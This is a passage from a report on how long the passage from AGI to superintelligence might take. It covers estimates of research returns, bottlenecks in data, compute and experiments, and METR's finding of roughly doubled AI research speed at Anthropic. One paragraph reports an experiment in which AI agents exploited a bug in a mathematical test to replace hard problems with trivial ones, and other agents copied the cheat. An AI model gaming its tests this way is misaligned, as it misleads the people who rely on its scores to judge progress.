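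The better estimates come from Epoch AI, which measures effort by the number of researchers or papers in a field. Its central estimate of *r* for image recognition was 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Eth and Davidson then adjusted for two factors such estimates miss. Gains from improvements after the main training, such as fine-tuning, multiply the gains in training efficiency, and new capabilities count for more than doing old tasks more efficiently. With these included, their best guess for *r* was about 1 to 4. They lowered it to 0.5 to 2 because computing power was growing quickly during past software progress but wouldn't be in a software-only explosion.

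Ho and Whitfill (2025) updated the figures for Epoch AI in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. Using counts of papers, they found central values between 1.2 and 1.9 for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Language models had the highest central value and the only 90% range entirely above 1, from about 1.1 to 3.2.

Their second method, which measures effort by what OpenAI put into research from 2022 to 2025, gives a lower estimate of *r*. The company's spending on computing grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while the training efficiency of language models improved about threefold. With two-thirds of the weight on computing, *r* is just under 1. Ho and Whitfill also calculate that if research needs both researchers and computing power for experiments, all their estimates should fall by about two-thirds, to below 1.

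| Source | What the estimate covers | *r* |
|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson, citing Epoch AI | Image recognition | 1.4 (0.8 to 2.4) |
| Same | Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Same | Linear programming, a type of optimization | 1.1 |
| Same | Data efficiency in reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
| Same | Solvers for logic puzzles | 3.5 |
| Eth and Davidson | Best guess for AI software, with hardware growing | 1 to 4 |
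| Eth and Davidson | Best guess with hardware fixed | 0.5 to 2 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Three fields of AI, from counts of papers | 1.2 to 1.9 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models, from OpenAI's staff and computing | Just under 1 |
| Ho and Whitfill | All their estimates, allowing for scarce computing power | Below 1 |

Chan and colleagues estimate how fast progress would be if the higher figures held. They average Ho and Whitfill's values for the three fields, which gives a λ of 1.40, a β of 1.01 and an *r* of about 1.4. In their calculation, the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 76% as long as the one before. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, AI progress would be more than ten times as fast as today, and a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

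That λ is suspiciously high. A value of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress, when duplicated work should make it less than double. The estimate may be high because computing power also grew enormously while the field was adding researchers. If *r* stays at 1.4 but λ is set to 1, β falls to about 0.7 and the tenfold acceleration takes about 23 months. That delays the explosion by half a year, but it wouldn't happen at all if *r* were really below 1.

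The estimates in the table are also less independent than they look. Most come from Epoch AI, and Chan and colleagues, including Eth and Davidson, also rely on Epoch AI's numbers. The evidence makes a software explosion a serious possibility, but it is too weak to show that one is likely. Eth and Davidson relied heavily on their judgment about factors missing from the data when they concluded that an explosion is "at least decently likely" if people do nothing to prevent it.

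*r* won't stay the same throughout an explosion either, and must eventually fall to zero, when the available computers can't run any better software. Eth and Davidson see no reason for that limit to be just above human level. Humans are presumably the first animals on Earth clever enough to do science, rather than the cleverest possible. Developers will also probably train the first AI researchers with far more computation than a human brain uses while growing up, which suggests that learning could become much more efficient. By the same reasoning, the earlier AGI arrives, the more likely it is to set off an explosion, because people will have used up fewer of the easy improvements.

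### More than one feedback loop

AI could improve more than software. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model an economy in which research in one sector makes research in others more productive. For example, better software helps to design better chips, which can then run more AI researchers. In a second feedback loop, higher economic output pays for more research, which raises output further.

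Growth becomes explosive in this model if the loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns, which can happen even if *r* is below 1 for software alone. In a simulation that Davidson and colleagues matched to trends in AI, full automation of software research and just 5% automation in other sectors led to infinite growth within six years.

Infinity only means that the model no longer applies, and AI could become superintelligent well before that point. But six years is much longer than the 14 months to two years that Altman's 2026 forecasts imply. Chips take time to design and factories take time to build, so the wider loops make an eventual explosion more likely but don't speed up progress much in the first year after AGI.

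### What the models leave out

All of these calculations measure the number of AI researchers but mostly not their quality. *A* usually measures efficiency, so the models describe a growing number of researchers of the same quality. Ord calls this an efficiency explosion, or a labor explosion, and says that there is still no model of an actual intelligence explosion. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) criticizes the standard model for implying that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. The paper separates efficiency from capability, which it defines as the share of AI research tasks that AI can do.

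This omission could make the models underestimate or overestimate the pace of progress. Ord considers them something like a lower bound, because AI researchers could choose to make their successors smarter whenever that worked better than making them cheaper. Ho and Whitfill are less sure. The true *r* could be higher, because a small gain in intelligence might be worth many extra researchers, or lower, because intelligence itself may have grown much more slowly than efficiency.

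The models also put no limit on how much research can be done in parallel. Ho and Whitfill note that, taken literally, the models predict infinite progress almost immediately if the workforce is large enough, but even infinitely many top AI researchers couldn't achieve that in five minutes. Economists have tested the underlying theory on inputs that grow by a few percent a year, and nobody knows whether it holds when inputs grow a thousandfold.

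Ord adds that each round of improvement takes time, because an AI has to develop its successor before the successor can start work. Ord proves that growth can't reach infinity at a finite date unless this interval shrinks toward zero. Growth can still be faster than exponential without reaching infinity. If the growth rate rises with the logarithm of *A*, for example, progress keeps accelerating indefinitely, but the usual equation can't represent this case. For the gap between AGI and superintelligence, the length of each round matters more than whether growth would ever reach infinity. If it takes five generations of AI to get from one to the other and each takes three months, the gap is 15 months.

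A vast AI workforce with poor research taste might spend most of its effort on ideas that a good scientist would quickly reject. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) includes research taste among the things economists still have to model. The AI Futures Project's model includes it, but the results depend heavily on a guess about how quickly AI's taste improves.

Finally, the simple version of the model starts when AI takes over *all* AI research, but real automation is gradual. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden have modeled a mix of human and AI researchers in which AI's share rises over time. Chan and colleagues argue that AI research may be among the first jobs that AI can do in full, because it happens mostly on computers, has many clear measures of success, and is the work that AI companies know best. In that case, some of the doublings in the table would already have happened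 by the time AGI arrives.

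## What could make the passage take many years?

The calculations that predict a fast passage assume that a large enough AI workforce can keep improving AI. The passage could take many years if progress came to depend on things a larger workforce can't supply, such as new data, money, electricity or the results of slow experiments. Genewein and colleagues list the main bottlenecks of this kind and offer at least one counter to each. They treat how much each one matters as an open research question, and can't say which would hold up progress for years and which would only slow it.

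### Data, money and energy

Companies first train language models on text that people wrote, and the models have grown faster than the supply of new text. According to one forecast, suitable text will run out this decade. AI can write more, but models that learn repeatedly from their own unfiltered output stop improving and sometimes get worse. Genewein and colleagues reply that a model can use extra computing power to find better answers than it normally gives, and the next model can learn from those. AlphaZero taught itself chess in much this way. Simulations and the experience of AI agents can supply more data. If companies can expand these sources as fast as their computing power, a shortage of data would slow progress but not stop it.

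The research group Forethought adds that better software, by definition, gets the same ability from less computing power and less data, so a software explosion wouldn't need ever more data. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, describes a study he paid for that compared public training datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress than better designs did, but most of the improvement in data came from filtering text and generating synthetic text. Human researchers do this work without being experts in anything but AI, and an AI system could presumably do it too, so the finding doesn't necessarily support the idea of a data wall. This reasoning is weaker for skills such as surgery or negotiation, where much of what experts know has never been written down.

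Money is a harder limit. If annual spending on AI hardware started at $100 billion and kept growing about 2.5-fold a year, it would reach almost $10 trillion after five years and about $950 trillion after ten, several times the output of the world economy. Spending growth therefore has to slow within a decade, unless AI makes the economy itself grow explosively.

A slowdown in spending could greatly lengthen the gap. If spending stopped growing but chips and algorithms kept improving as before, a thousandfold rise in effective compute would take five years instead of the current three or so. But *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* points out that algorithms have so far improved only while computing power was also growing. If they stopped improving when spending levelled off, effective compute would grow only through cheaper chips, at 1.5-fold a year, and a thousandfold rise would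 take 17 years.

The recent pace may also be unusually fast. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown a thousandfold since the beginning of 2022, and attributes much of the speed to existing resources. Factories were already making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and could switch to AI chips. Huge amounts of digital text were also available, but industry can use up such reserves only once. New data centers also need electricity and land, and local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026. Even with enough chips, moving data between them can take up a growing share of computing time.

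Genewein and colleagues counter that revenue from AI can fund its growth, and that AI can make chips, power use and algorithms more efficient. They think funding limits could slow progress only slightly if new algorithms drive it, but could slow it greatly if it relies on scale alone.

### Today's networks and human concepts

Today's kind of neural network may not be good enough, however large it gets. Genewein and colleagues list several persistent weaknesses, including made-up facts, poor judgment of uncertainty and vulnerability to malicious instructions hidden in text. These are all less severe in newer models, and researchers have so far added new components without starting again. It is unclear whether that will continue. Even AI well short of AGI could help find a replacement for this kind of network.

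If today's networks can't reach AGI, this bottleneck delays AGI itself. It lengthens the gap mainly under a lenient definition of AGI, which a system could meet without being able to learn on the job.

AI's reliance on human concepts could slow its progress more after AGI than before. Alexander Lerchner, one of the DeepMind report's authors, argues that AI trained on human writing may be confined to the ideas in it. Genewein and colleagues illustrate this by imagining a modern model trained on text that is as plentiful as today's but includes only the science known before Newton. They think it highly improbable that such a model could arrive at general relativity without the concepts of calculus, universal gravitation or electromagnetism. On this view, AI is approaching human ability quickly because people have already done the slow work of inventing concepts, and it would surpass them more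 slowly.

They counter that a collective of AGIs could become superintelligent even if each one stayed near human level, and that AI that learned by interacting with the world might form its own concepts. Patel uses almost the same thought experiment in the opposite way. He proposes measuring how quickly an AI that has read nothing written after 1700 could work out general relativity, and then improving AI on that measure. A good score would be strong evidence against the barrier. AI's recent mathematical proofs are weaker evidence, because a proof can solve a famous problem without new concepts.

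### Harder research and missing tests

Research usually becomes harder as a field matures. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in 2020 that keeping up Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Expanding the human workforce that much took decades. Genewein and colleagues reply that a company could run 18 times as many AI researchers within hours by moving computers from other work. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, the larger AI workforce would cost no more than the original one after about 15 months. They lean toward considering this bottleneck minor, but their reply covers only the researchers' thinking, and more researchers will also want to run more experiments.

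AI researchers also need to know whether each change has made AI better. Today's tests mostly compare AI with people or with answers that people can check, and nobody has designed a practical test of general ability far above human level. Strong AI agents can exploit mistakes in a test. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which a group of agents had to prove mathematical conjectures for a simulated conference. One discovered a bug that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and others copied the trick. A system that used a flawed test to guide its own improvement would get better at cheating while its scores went up.

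Some agents in the same experiment reported the cheating and organized a boycott, which suggests that AI could help by monitoring other AI. Patel thinks that AI research already has good measures, above all how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. He also argues that progress on narrow tests tends to carry over to other tasks, citing the transformer, which researchers invented to improve translation and which now underlies today's language models. However, predicting human text well is only indirect evidence of an ability that no human has. Genewein and colleagues call a slowdown caused by inadequate tests "a serious possibility".

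The last bottleneck on their list is a deliberate slowdown, which governments or companies could choose even if every technical problem had a solution.

### Steps that don't speed up

Any step that AI can't accelerate limits the whole process. Suppose AI does a share *p* of the work *s* times as fast, and the rest takes as long as before. The whole then speeds up by:

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

The work that AI doesn't speed up limits how much faster a whole project can go, a principle computer engineers call Amdahl's law. If a project takes 100 days and AI does 80% of the work 12 times as fast, that part shrinks from 80 days to 6.7. The other 20 days remain, so the project takes 26.7 days, a speedup of 3.75. Even infinitely fast AI would leave those 20 days, so the speedup can't exceed 5. If superintelligence were 20 years of ordinary research away from AGI, the passage would take more than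 five years with a speedup of 3.75 and at least four years with infinitely fast AI.

The usual reply is that both the work and the share of it that AI can do, *p*, change over time. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* models research with AI taking over more tasks from people as it improves. Raising *p* from 0.8 to 0.95 lifts the limit on the speedup from 5 times to 20 times. But the model covers only thinking tasks and leaves out experiments that may be held up by a shortage of computing power.

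People can also rearrange work around the slow step. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) borrows the economist Charles Jones's idea that a sudden influx of workers doesn't help much at first, because they lack equipment, but helps more as firms find methods that use the extra labor well. A laboratory with plenty of AI researchers and few computers could plan each experiment more carefully, make it smaller and stop it early if it was failing. Fast-thinking AI might reorganize research in days or weeks, while human firms take years. This is a good reply when researchers can get the same information another way, but not when they have to wait for something like a chemical reaction.

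*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* predicts that uneven help from AI will produce "growth spurts". Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. If AI cuts that process's computing needs to almost nothing, overall efficiency roughly doubles, and then progress stalls until AI can improve the other process. Some processes also have limited room to improve. For example, code that already achieves half of a chip's possible performance can become at most twice as fast. A long gap could therefore include months of very rapid progress, which observers might mistake for the start of an intelligence explosion.

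### Can researchers substitute for computing power?

AI companies disagree with some economists less about whether experiments matter than about how far clever researchers can manage without them. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If σ is above 1, extra thinking can make up for scarce computing power. If it is below 1, the two are complements, and progress reaches a maximum speed however many researchers there are. In the standard formula, the speed of progress *Y* depends on computing power *K* and research labor *L*:

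*Y* = (α*K*^ρ + (1 − α)*L*^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here α (alpha) is the relative importance of the two inputs. Forethought sets it to one half, holds computing power fixed and lets research labor go to infinity. The maximum speed then depends only on σ.

| σ | ρ | Maximum speed, compared with today |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −1 | 2 times |
| 0.67 | −0.5 | 4 times |
| 0.71 | −0.4 | 6 times |
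| 0.83 | −0.2 | 32 times |
| 0.87 | −0.15 | About 100 times |
| 0.91 | −0.1 | About 1,000 times |
| 1 | 0 | No maximum |

In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett cite an estimate of 0.7 for the elasticity of substitution between labor and capital in American manufacturing. They argue that, with that value, a software explosion would end before AI had become even ten times as efficient. Further progress would then require companies to obtain more chips.

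Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ for AI research itself. They collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and compared the price of computing power with researchers' pay. If companies use much more computing power per researcher when computing power becomes cheaper relative to pay, the two are substitutes. Their first estimate of σ was 2.58, high enough for a software explosion to be plausible.

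The second version counted experiments close in size to the largest models. These experiments have become more expensive, because models have grown faster than computing power has become cheaper. Companies nevertheless spent a growing share of their money on computing, which suggests that they couldn't replace large experiments with more researchers. The estimate of σ was −0.10, which is an impossible value but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments, so an explosion would require ideas to become easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible.

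Their data can't settle which version is right. They had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed that every company always spent a third as much on it as on training models. The exact fraction doesn't matter, but their estimates could be badly wrong if it changed over time. The first result is also less secure, falling from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the dividing line, when they calculated the price of computing differently. The second result stayed near or below zero in every check.

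Forethought makes several arguments for a value close to 1. The manufacturing estimates come from cases in which the ratio of labor to capital changed about twofold, whereas an AI workforce could grow by many orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of having more workers, not smarter ones. In a small survey, eight AI researchers guessed that AI would progress six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the company's best instead of its median. More efficient algorithms also allow more experiments on the same computers, so the supply of experiments isn't really fixed.

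That last argument works for experiments of a given size, but skeptics care about experiments near the frontier. Forethought answers that the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run has fallen over the past decade, yet progress didn't slow. This is good evidence that researchers can learn from small experiments, but weaker evidence about what would happen with a fixed stock of computers, because total computing power grew enormously over that decade.

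Better algorithms may also need bigger models to be useful. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites evidence that past improvements helped large models much more than small ones. It gives an extreme example in which capability equals training compute multiplied by either algorithm quality or training compute, whichever is smaller. With training compute fixed at 100, raising algorithm quality from 10 to 100 makes capability ten times as high, but raising it from 100 to 1,000 has no effect until training compute also increases. In that case, AI researchers could develop better algorithms years before there are enough chips to benefit from them.

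Experiments could resolve much of this dispute. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving research teams randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing their progress. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the staff, twice the computing power or both.

Forethought doubts that computing power is a decisive limit. It thinks a shortage is unlikely to block the early stages of an intelligence explosion but could well stop the later ones. Even so, it gives only a 10% to 40% chance that AI software could improve effective compute 100,000-fold, equal to about five years of recent growth, in under a year without more hardware.

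A limit on the speed of progress makes the gap long only if superintelligence is far from AGI. At six times today's speed, ten years of progress would take 20 months, and fifty years of progress would take more than eight years. The real times would be longer, because research gets harder and today's speed depends on a growing supply of chips.

### Can explosive growth last?

The philosopher David Thorstad argued in 2024 that believers in an intelligence explosion assume far more growth than their evidence supports. For an explosion to happen, AI has to improve itself at an accelerating rate through many rounds, even as good ideas become harder to find, slow steps hold up fast ones and physical resources run out. Genewein and colleagues cite Thorstad when they call sustained hyperbolic growth, which would reach infinity at a finite date, "a strong assumption". They note that growth in finite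 systems usually follows an S-shaped curve, rising steeply and then leveling off.

Current figures give Thorstad some support. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* estimates that for acceleration to sustain itself, each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, would have to raise research effort by about 15%. Anthropic's public models gained 16 points between February 2025 and mid-2026. Its staff reported a fourfold productivity gain, which is very likely too high, and even that amounts to only about 9% per point. The paper adds that the benefit per point has been rising, so AI could still cross the threshold soon.

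Thorstad's argument is strongest against a literal singularity, but reaching superintelligence only requires growth to last long enough to cover the distance from AGI. If that distance is ten doublings of software efficiency, an S-curve that levels off after twelve is enough. The outcome therefore depends on where the curve flattens, and Genewein and colleagues say nobody knows where that is for automated AI research.

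Erdil expects AI to transform the economy more by doing ordinary work than by doing research. In the Epoch AI article, Erdil and Barnett calculate that spending on research and development has produced only about 20% of the growth in American labor productivity since 1988. The United States also spends about 20 times as much on labor in general as on research labor, so AI companies have more to gain from automating ordinary jobs than research.

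Erdil and Barnett also think research is harder to automate than it looks. They reviewed 14 tasks that medical scientists do and judged that AI could do only six by abstract reasoning alone. Others involve handling tissue samples, operating equipment or running long projects. By the time AI can do all of this, it will be able to do most other jobs too. They therefore expect years or decades of gradual automation, driven mainly by more computing power, with economic growth paying for the chips. This would be slower than a software explosion, but many people would still lose their jobs along the way.

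The economic part of this argument gives only limited support for a long gap. Research could account for a small share of AI's revenue and still determine how quickly AI improves, and companies have strong reasons to automate their own laboratories. Medical science is also a poor guide to AI research, because AI research doesn't need tissue samples. Erdil and Barnett also argued in 2025 that automating much of programming hadn't noticeably sped up research. METR has since estimated a speedup at Anthropic that was mostly due to AI, which makes their point much less persuasive.

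Erdil has a separate reason to doubt a software explosion. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he says there isn't enough evidence to expect a fixed pool of computers and data to support many orders of magnitude of improvement. Daniel Kokotajlo, who considers such an explosion more likely than not within three years, replied that problems such as AI's need for so much data would "melt away" once AI had taken over AI research. This holds only if the acceleration starts before those problems become the bottleneck.

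### When superintelligence has to master the physical world

Some definitions of superintelligence make a long gap more likely because they include laboratory science, medicine and engineering. By Amdahl's law, the tenfold speedup that Genewein and colleagues require of an ASI is impossible in any field where more than a tenth of the work can't be accelerated. In biology, that share could easily be more than a tenth, because cells need time to grow and some trials have to follow patients for years, however quickly an AI can analyze the results.

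The need for physical experiments could slow progress, a limit Genewein and colleagues call the "embodied bottleneck". AI can propose a new physical law or biological mechanism quickly, but tests can run only as fast as chemical reactions and moving machinery allow. Simulations help in some fields, but they can't predict an organism or the weather precisely for long. If AI also had to discover new concepts from raw observations, its intelligence might grow only as fast as experimental science advances.

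Better AI can reduce the delay without removing it. It could choose more informative experiments, run many at once and learn more from old data. The fields that remain slow may be few enough to fall outside "virtually every". But each slow field that does count adds the time needed to build its laboratories, collect its data and correct early mistakes.

If superintelligence needs much more computing power than AGI, making the chips and building the factories would add further delay. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, distinguishes the feedback loop in which AI improves software from those in which it designs better chips and builds more of them. Better chips must be manufactured and tested, while making more chips requires new factories, machines and power plants. Second Thoughts notes that existing factories can easily switch to new designs, so better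 chips could arrive well before many more chips do. Robots might eventually build factories faster, but people or earlier machines would first have to build the robots.

None of this would necessarily delay superintelligence as Altman has described it, because an AI could run a company or a large laboratory better than any person even if it had to wait for experiments and deliveries, as human directors do. But the same AI might need many more years of laboratory work and construction to meet DeepMind's definition.

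## Is AI already speeding up AI research?

AI is already speeding up AI research at Anthropic, according to the outside evaluators who have seen most of the company's internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5, estimates a twofold speedup, due mostly to AI. If the estimate is right, part of the speedup that theorists expected after AGI has begun before most people agree that AGI exists.

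### What METR found at Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, with the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. Anthropic did not pay METR but let it use Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyze the data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

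The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). According to *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), the new trend line on METR's chart rises by 29 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 15 points a year.

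The estimate depends partly on models the public can't use. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR included three of them, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October. Anthropic had earlier published an estimate of 1.7 without the newest models, so adding them raised the figure but didn't create the trend.

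METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. At 1.9 times the old pace, 80% of the increase is 0.72, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one, and other causes alone to about 1.2 times. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't one of those other causes. It thinks causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

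AI mostly assists human researchers. METR found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, though researchers described "signs of life". So the doubling came from people working with AI, and AI does not yet design its successors alone.

METR also looked for bottlenecks likely to stop progress from speeding up further, and saw no evidence of a significant one in the next 12 months in algorithms, data, or computing power for training and experiments. But its view of the individual bottlenecks changed several times as more information came in, and thezvi quotes METR as writing that it was "not confident" in the assessment. A 12-month outlook also leaves out limits that might take several years to matter, such as the cost of ever larger data centers.

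### How certain is the doubling?

METR's overall range of about 1.3 to 3 times is wide. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate from the index alone varies from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 times when METR counts models from all developers. METR says this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later gains, or because Anthropic's models are less finely tuned to the tests than its competitors' models.

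Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, in which case a return to a normal pace would look like an acceleration. The tests are another weakness, because they mostly consist of well-specified tasks with easily checked answers, and Anthropic's models are close to the maximum score on a growing number of them. A company could double its pace on such tasks without becoming twice as good at choosing research projects or managing a long one.

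Anthropic's employees report a far larger effect. In informal polls in October, they estimated that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considers these polls very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into their answers and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

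There were already good reasons to distrust such estimates. In a trial with tools from early 2025, METR (2025) found that experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI, though they believed it had made them faster. In a May 2026 review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) criticized the company's staff survey for its small sample and its framing, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". According to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, even a fourfold gain would mean that Anthropic would be equally well off if it gave up AI but every technical employee could do four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, in one. In April, Redwood Research considered a gain that large very unlikely.

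Counts of code have a similar flaw. Anthropic's engineers produced eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they once had, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. METR researcher Thomas Kwa, writing in a personal capacity, reasons that if each piece of code required a fixed amount of other work, and that work originally filled half an engineer's day, faster coding could at most double the amount of code. An eightfold rise suggests that engineers can partly replace other work with extra code, or that much of the extra code is worth less.

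Large gains in researchers' productivity can produce much smaller gains in overall progress, because research also needs computing power and includes steps that AI doesn't speed up. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd estimated in spring 2026 that if AI made researchers 1.6 times as productive, AI progress would be only about 1.2 times as fast. Anthropic estimated that even a fourfold gain in productivity would less than double the pace of progress. Staff who report a twelvefold gain in productivity and evaluators who find a twofold acceleration in progress could therefore both be roughly right.

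Readers can't check METR's central conclusion because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of the bottlenecks. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that the redactions make METR's work harder to check but defended them, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He also wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

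METR also disclosed that one team member discussed a job with Anthropic during this period and turned down an offer. A colleague without that conflict of interest reviewed the member's work. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports some disagreement within the team. METR's private evidence may be stronger than what it published, as thezvi believes, but METR says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

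### Anthropic's August risk report

Three months earlier, Anthropic's public August risk report gave a slightly lower figure, stating that AI was speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". A private version that METR read was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said the overall speedup might plausibly have passed two. METR calculated a speedup factor of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version.

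The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number. METR objected to the impression the wording left, writing that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. After reading the November assessment, METR's Ajeya Cotra went further and wrote that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy.

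### Other measures of the pace

OpenAI has published a different kind of evidence. Companies build a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text. In reinforcement learning, it practices tasks and is rewarded for doing them well. "Pretraining loss" measures how badly the model predicts text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. It doesn't include anything the model gains from reinforcement learning.

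In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki reported that GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on the company's own computer code, and GPT-4 about 0.91. At a loss of about 0.76, a model began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability that a model gave to the correct next piece of code rose from about 37% at 0.99 to 47% at 0.76. This rise of only about 10 percentage points separates the first ChatGPT from a system that solves open problems.

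*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, fits two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, 7.1 times as fast. The ratio is so high largely because pretraining had improved little before then. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi observes that there was hardly any difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later.

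Pachocki credits the steep drop in 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and less to automation. That is nearly the reverse of METR's guess about Anthropic. He also says that AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models, and that an "avalanche" of advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, explains the drop without any help from AI. On this account, OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up pretraining, then solved the problem, applied two years of accumulated human research at once and used computing power it already had. The numbers fit this quite well. At 0.156 a year, loss fell by about 0.12 between February and November. Spread over those nine months and the two years before them, that is 0.04 a year, or about twice the old rate instead of seven times.

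The Epoch Capabilities Index covers models from many companies and tests them after both stages of training. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) compared this index with three other measures. Three of the four, including the index and METR's time horizons, showed strong evidence of acceleration. The data best fit a jump when reasoning models appeared in 2024, followed by progress two to three times as fast as for earlier models. Reasoning models work through a problem in writing before they answer, and companies train them with far more reinforcement learning. The fourth measure, which allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

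Understanding AI gives time horizons of four minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024 and three hours for GPT-5 in August 2025. These figures imply a doubling time of about six months from GPT-4 to o1 and less than four months from o1 to GPT-5. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, estimates that time horizons grew about threefold a year before 2024 and tenfold a year after. It predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up so much of the computing budget that companies can no longer expand it quickly.

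| Measure | What it tracks | New pace compared with old | When the pace changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AECI | Test scores of Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones | 1.9 times | October 2025 |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Test scores of models from many companies | 2 to 3 times | 2024 |
| Time horizons | Length of software tasks a model can complete | About 2 times, counted in doublings | 2024 |
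| OpenAI's pretraining loss | Prediction of unseen code, before reinforcement learning | 7.1 times | February 2026 |

The first three measures are closely related. AECI is a version of the Epoch index, and Todd notes that it correlates well with time horizons, probably because both rely heavily on long coding tasks. All three reward the kind of work that companies can check automatically and therefore train for. If that work is unrepresentative, all three will be wrong in the same direction. Naam thinks this has happened, because between June and October the length of real research tasks that AI completed inside OpenAI grew much more slowly than projected from METR's tests.

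Pretraining loss is a more independent measure because it involves no graded tasks, but it can't confirm the other results. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, includes the company's loss curve and stresses that loss doesn't capture reinforcement learning. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss, yet their AECI scores rose from 130 to 133 to 140, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 differed by 0.002 in loss but by 22 points on the index. Test scores can therefore accelerate while pretraining loss barely changes, as they did at OpenAI in 2024.

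Test scores and pretraining provide two fairly separate signs that AI is improving faster, but only METR attributes most of an acceleration to AI.

### A trend or a one-time gain?

The length of the gap between AGI and superintelligence depends less on whether the pace of AI research has already doubled than on whether it will double again. Suppose that getting from AGI to superintelligence would take ten years at the old pace. The figures in the table are calculated from that assumption and are not a forecast.

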